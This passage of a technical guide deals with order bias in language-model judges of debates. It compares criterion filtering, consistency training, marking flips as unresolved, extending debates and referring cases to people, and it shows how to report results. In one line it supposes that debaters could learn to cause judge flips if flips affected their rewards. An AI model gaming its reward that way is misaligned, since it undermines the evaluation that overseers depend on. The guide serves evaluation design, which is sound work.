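Weighting fails when the rule keeps almost none of a group of debates. With an offset of 4, the rule keeps about 4% of the close debates, so each one kept has to represent 26. If the judge has no randomness, the rule discards every debate whose margin is smaller than the judge's offset, which leaves none in that group to weight.

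### Filtering criteria instead of debates

A developer can also apply the consistency check to parts of a verdict. In *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), a judge predicts which of two computer programs a person preferred. It writes criteria for the task, such as whether the output is easy to read, then compares the programs on each criterion in both orders. It can call a criterion tied or say the evidence is insufficient. The method discards any criterion whose verdict changes with the order, and a final judge uses the rest to pick a winner.

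Adding this filter raised accuracy from 63.6% to 64.6% on 3,785 pairs, a net gain of about 38 pairs. The paper gives no confidence interval for this gain. The filter removed at least one criterion from 92.9% of the pairs, so rejecting every pair with an unstable criterion would have left only about 7% of them.

According to the paper's text, the filter removed 25,464 criterion verdicts, or about 34%, but the totals before and after filtering, 75,177 and 55,511, differ by 19,666, or 26%. If the totals are right, the filter removed about a third of the verdicts for the first program and nearly half of the ties, but less than 2% of the verdicts for the second program. This is plausible because the judge favoured whichever program came first, so a verdict for the second was reached despite that bias.

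In the car-ban debate, the judge might favour A on safety and B on the burden for night workers in both orders, but change its verdict on fairness when the order is swapped. The filter would keep the first two verdicts and discard the third. This preserves more than dropping the whole debate, but fairness may matter most to the city's residents.

Someone still has to weigh safety against the burden on workers. The final judge in *CriterAlign* weighs them in only one order, so its choice may depend on position. Pan and colleagues found that judges' stable verdicts on such conflicts went to whichever side won more criteria.

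When two programs tie on a criterion, Li and colleagues have a model split it into up to two finer criteria and judge those. A developer could do the same with an unstable criterion instead of discarding its verdicts. For example, fairness could be split into who pays for the ban and who had a say in it.

### Training a steadier judge

A developer can train the judge to depend less on order, rather than correct its verdicts. *J1* compared two versions of an eight-billion-parameter judge. One was trained on both orders as separate examples, and the other was rewarded only when it was right in both. On a benchmark with checkable answers, the second version flipped on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 36.8% for the first, and was right in both orders on 43.9%, compared with 39.1%. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy in a single order.

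Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, put verdicts from both orders in one training group. Their algorithm samples 16 verdicts in each order and compares each verdict's reward with the average of all 32 and with the average for its own order. A verdict that is wrong only because of the order then scores poorly against correct ones from the other order. On 350 pairs of answers to hard reasoning questions, the share of verdicts that favored the same answer in both orders rose from 68.9% to 81.1%, and the share that were right in both orders rose from 49.1% to 56.9%.

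The order-consistent verdicts did not become more accurate in either study. Dividing the share of verdicts that were right in both orders by the share that did not flip gives about 62% for both versions of *J1*'s judge, and 71% before training and 70% after for *J4R*'s. Training still helped by giving the drop rule more verdicts to keep, since one of the two readings in a flip is always wrong, and about six in ten of the net additional consistent verdicts were right.

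Both methods require knowing which answer is better. *J1* had no human labels for open-ended requests, so it had a model slightly alter the user's request and answer the altered version, then treated that answer as the worse one. A developer could similarly remove the main argument from a speech about the car ban and train the judge to prefer the original. This would teach the judge to recognise a damaged speech, but not to decide which of two good speeches should win.

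Rewarding consistency without any reference label would be worse, because a judge that always chose the longer speech would never flip.

Training on questions with answer keys also may not carry over to other subjects. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning training lowered the accuracy of a model that was already a specialised judge from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety, but raised a general-purpose model's accuracy on the same test from 72.4% to 76.5%.

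*J1* also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so order can't affect its verdicts, but it can produce ties. The small version tied on 9.4% of the checkable pairs and ranked 53.8% correctly, while its pairwise counterpart got 43.9% right in both orders. In a debate, this approach suits opening speeches better than rebuttals, because a judge that reads one speech alone can't tell how well it answers the opponent's.

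### Treating a flip as a result

When a judge gives conflicting verdicts on a value question, a developer may not want to pick a winner. The developer could instead record the debate as *unresolved*, which means only that the judge didn't settle the question. Training on a tie label would teach the model that the two sides are equal.

The developer could use unresolved debates to train the model to explain a conflict, such as the one between calmer streets and longer journeys, without choosing a side. The "unresolved" label should stay out of the debaters' rewards, since the losing side might otherwise learn to cause flips. The tests should also include clear moral cases, because a model can start to call those unresolved too, as the small model of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did when given random examples.

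Another option is to continue the debate, using the judge's two explanations to choose what to discuss next. In the car-ban debate, the judge relied on permits in one explanation and asked who pays in the other, so both debaters could write another speech on who would pay for the permits, without seeing each other's. The judge could then read the longer debate in both orders.

The developer should fix the number of extra rounds in advance instead of extending the debate until the verdicts match. An undecided judge that answers at random gives matching verdicts half the time, so with up to three attempts, 87.5% of perfectly balanced debates will end with an order-consistent winner chosen by chance.

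The developer can also refer flipped debates to people. In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi set a confidence level below which a judge passes a case on, so that its remaining verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. Setting this level requires human labels, and on a contested question, a high rate of agreement with the majority may hide a large minority. The developer should therefore record how many people chose each side.

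Human readers can also help explain a flip. If nearly all of them favour the same side and find the choice easy, the judge probably misread the debate. If they divide evenly, the question is probably contested. Five readers are too few to establish this for one debate, because an even split among five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. People should also read a random sample of the order-consistent debates, because reading only the flips would miss errors that the judge makes in both orders.

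### Choosing an approach and reporting the results

In the table, a symmetric debate is one whose speeches can trade places on the page.

| Approach | What the judge returns | Reference labels | Debate format | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the log-odds | Probabilities | Not needed | Symmetric | Probabilities stuck near 0 or 1, or unequal offsets |
| Fit an order term | Winners, with or without ties | Not needed | Symmetric | Offsets that vary in ways the model omits |
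| Reweight the kept debates | Winners, repeated for a sample | Not needed | Symmetric | Retention near zero |
| Filter criteria | A winner for each criterion | Not needed | Symmetric | Conflicts between the remaining criteria |
| Train the judge for consistency | Winners | Needed | Symmetric | Value questions unlike the training data |
| Score each speech alone | Scores | Needed for training | Any, if each speech makes sense alone | Rebuttals |
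| Label flips as unresolved | Winners | Not needed | Symmetric | Models that learn to avoid clear answers |
| Continue the debate | Winners | Not needed | Symmetric | Agreement by chance after repeated attempts |
| Refer a sample to people | Any output | Not needed | Any | Cost, and too few readers per debate |

For a symmetric debate on a value question, if the judge's probabilities are usable, averaging the log-odds is the simplest choice. If they are not, an order term is the natural substitute. Both methods keep the close debates in the data, but neither shows whether the judge's content margin reflects good judgment, so a human sample is still worth collecting.

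A developer who uses a consistency rule should report the flip rate and how many flips favoured each position. They should also report how often the verdict changes when the judge reads the same order again, because readers need that figure to separate the effect of order from randomness.

Coverage by topic shows which kinds of questions the rule removed. An overall figure can hide large differences, such as those between countries in Seo's image test.

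The developer should also report results on the dropped cases. Where an answer key exists, these results are the accuracy of the averaged verdicts, like the 60% for Kirin's evaluator. For value questions, the developer can ask the trained model the dropped questions, count how often it gives a firm answer, and compare those answers with how people's answers split on a sample of the same questions.
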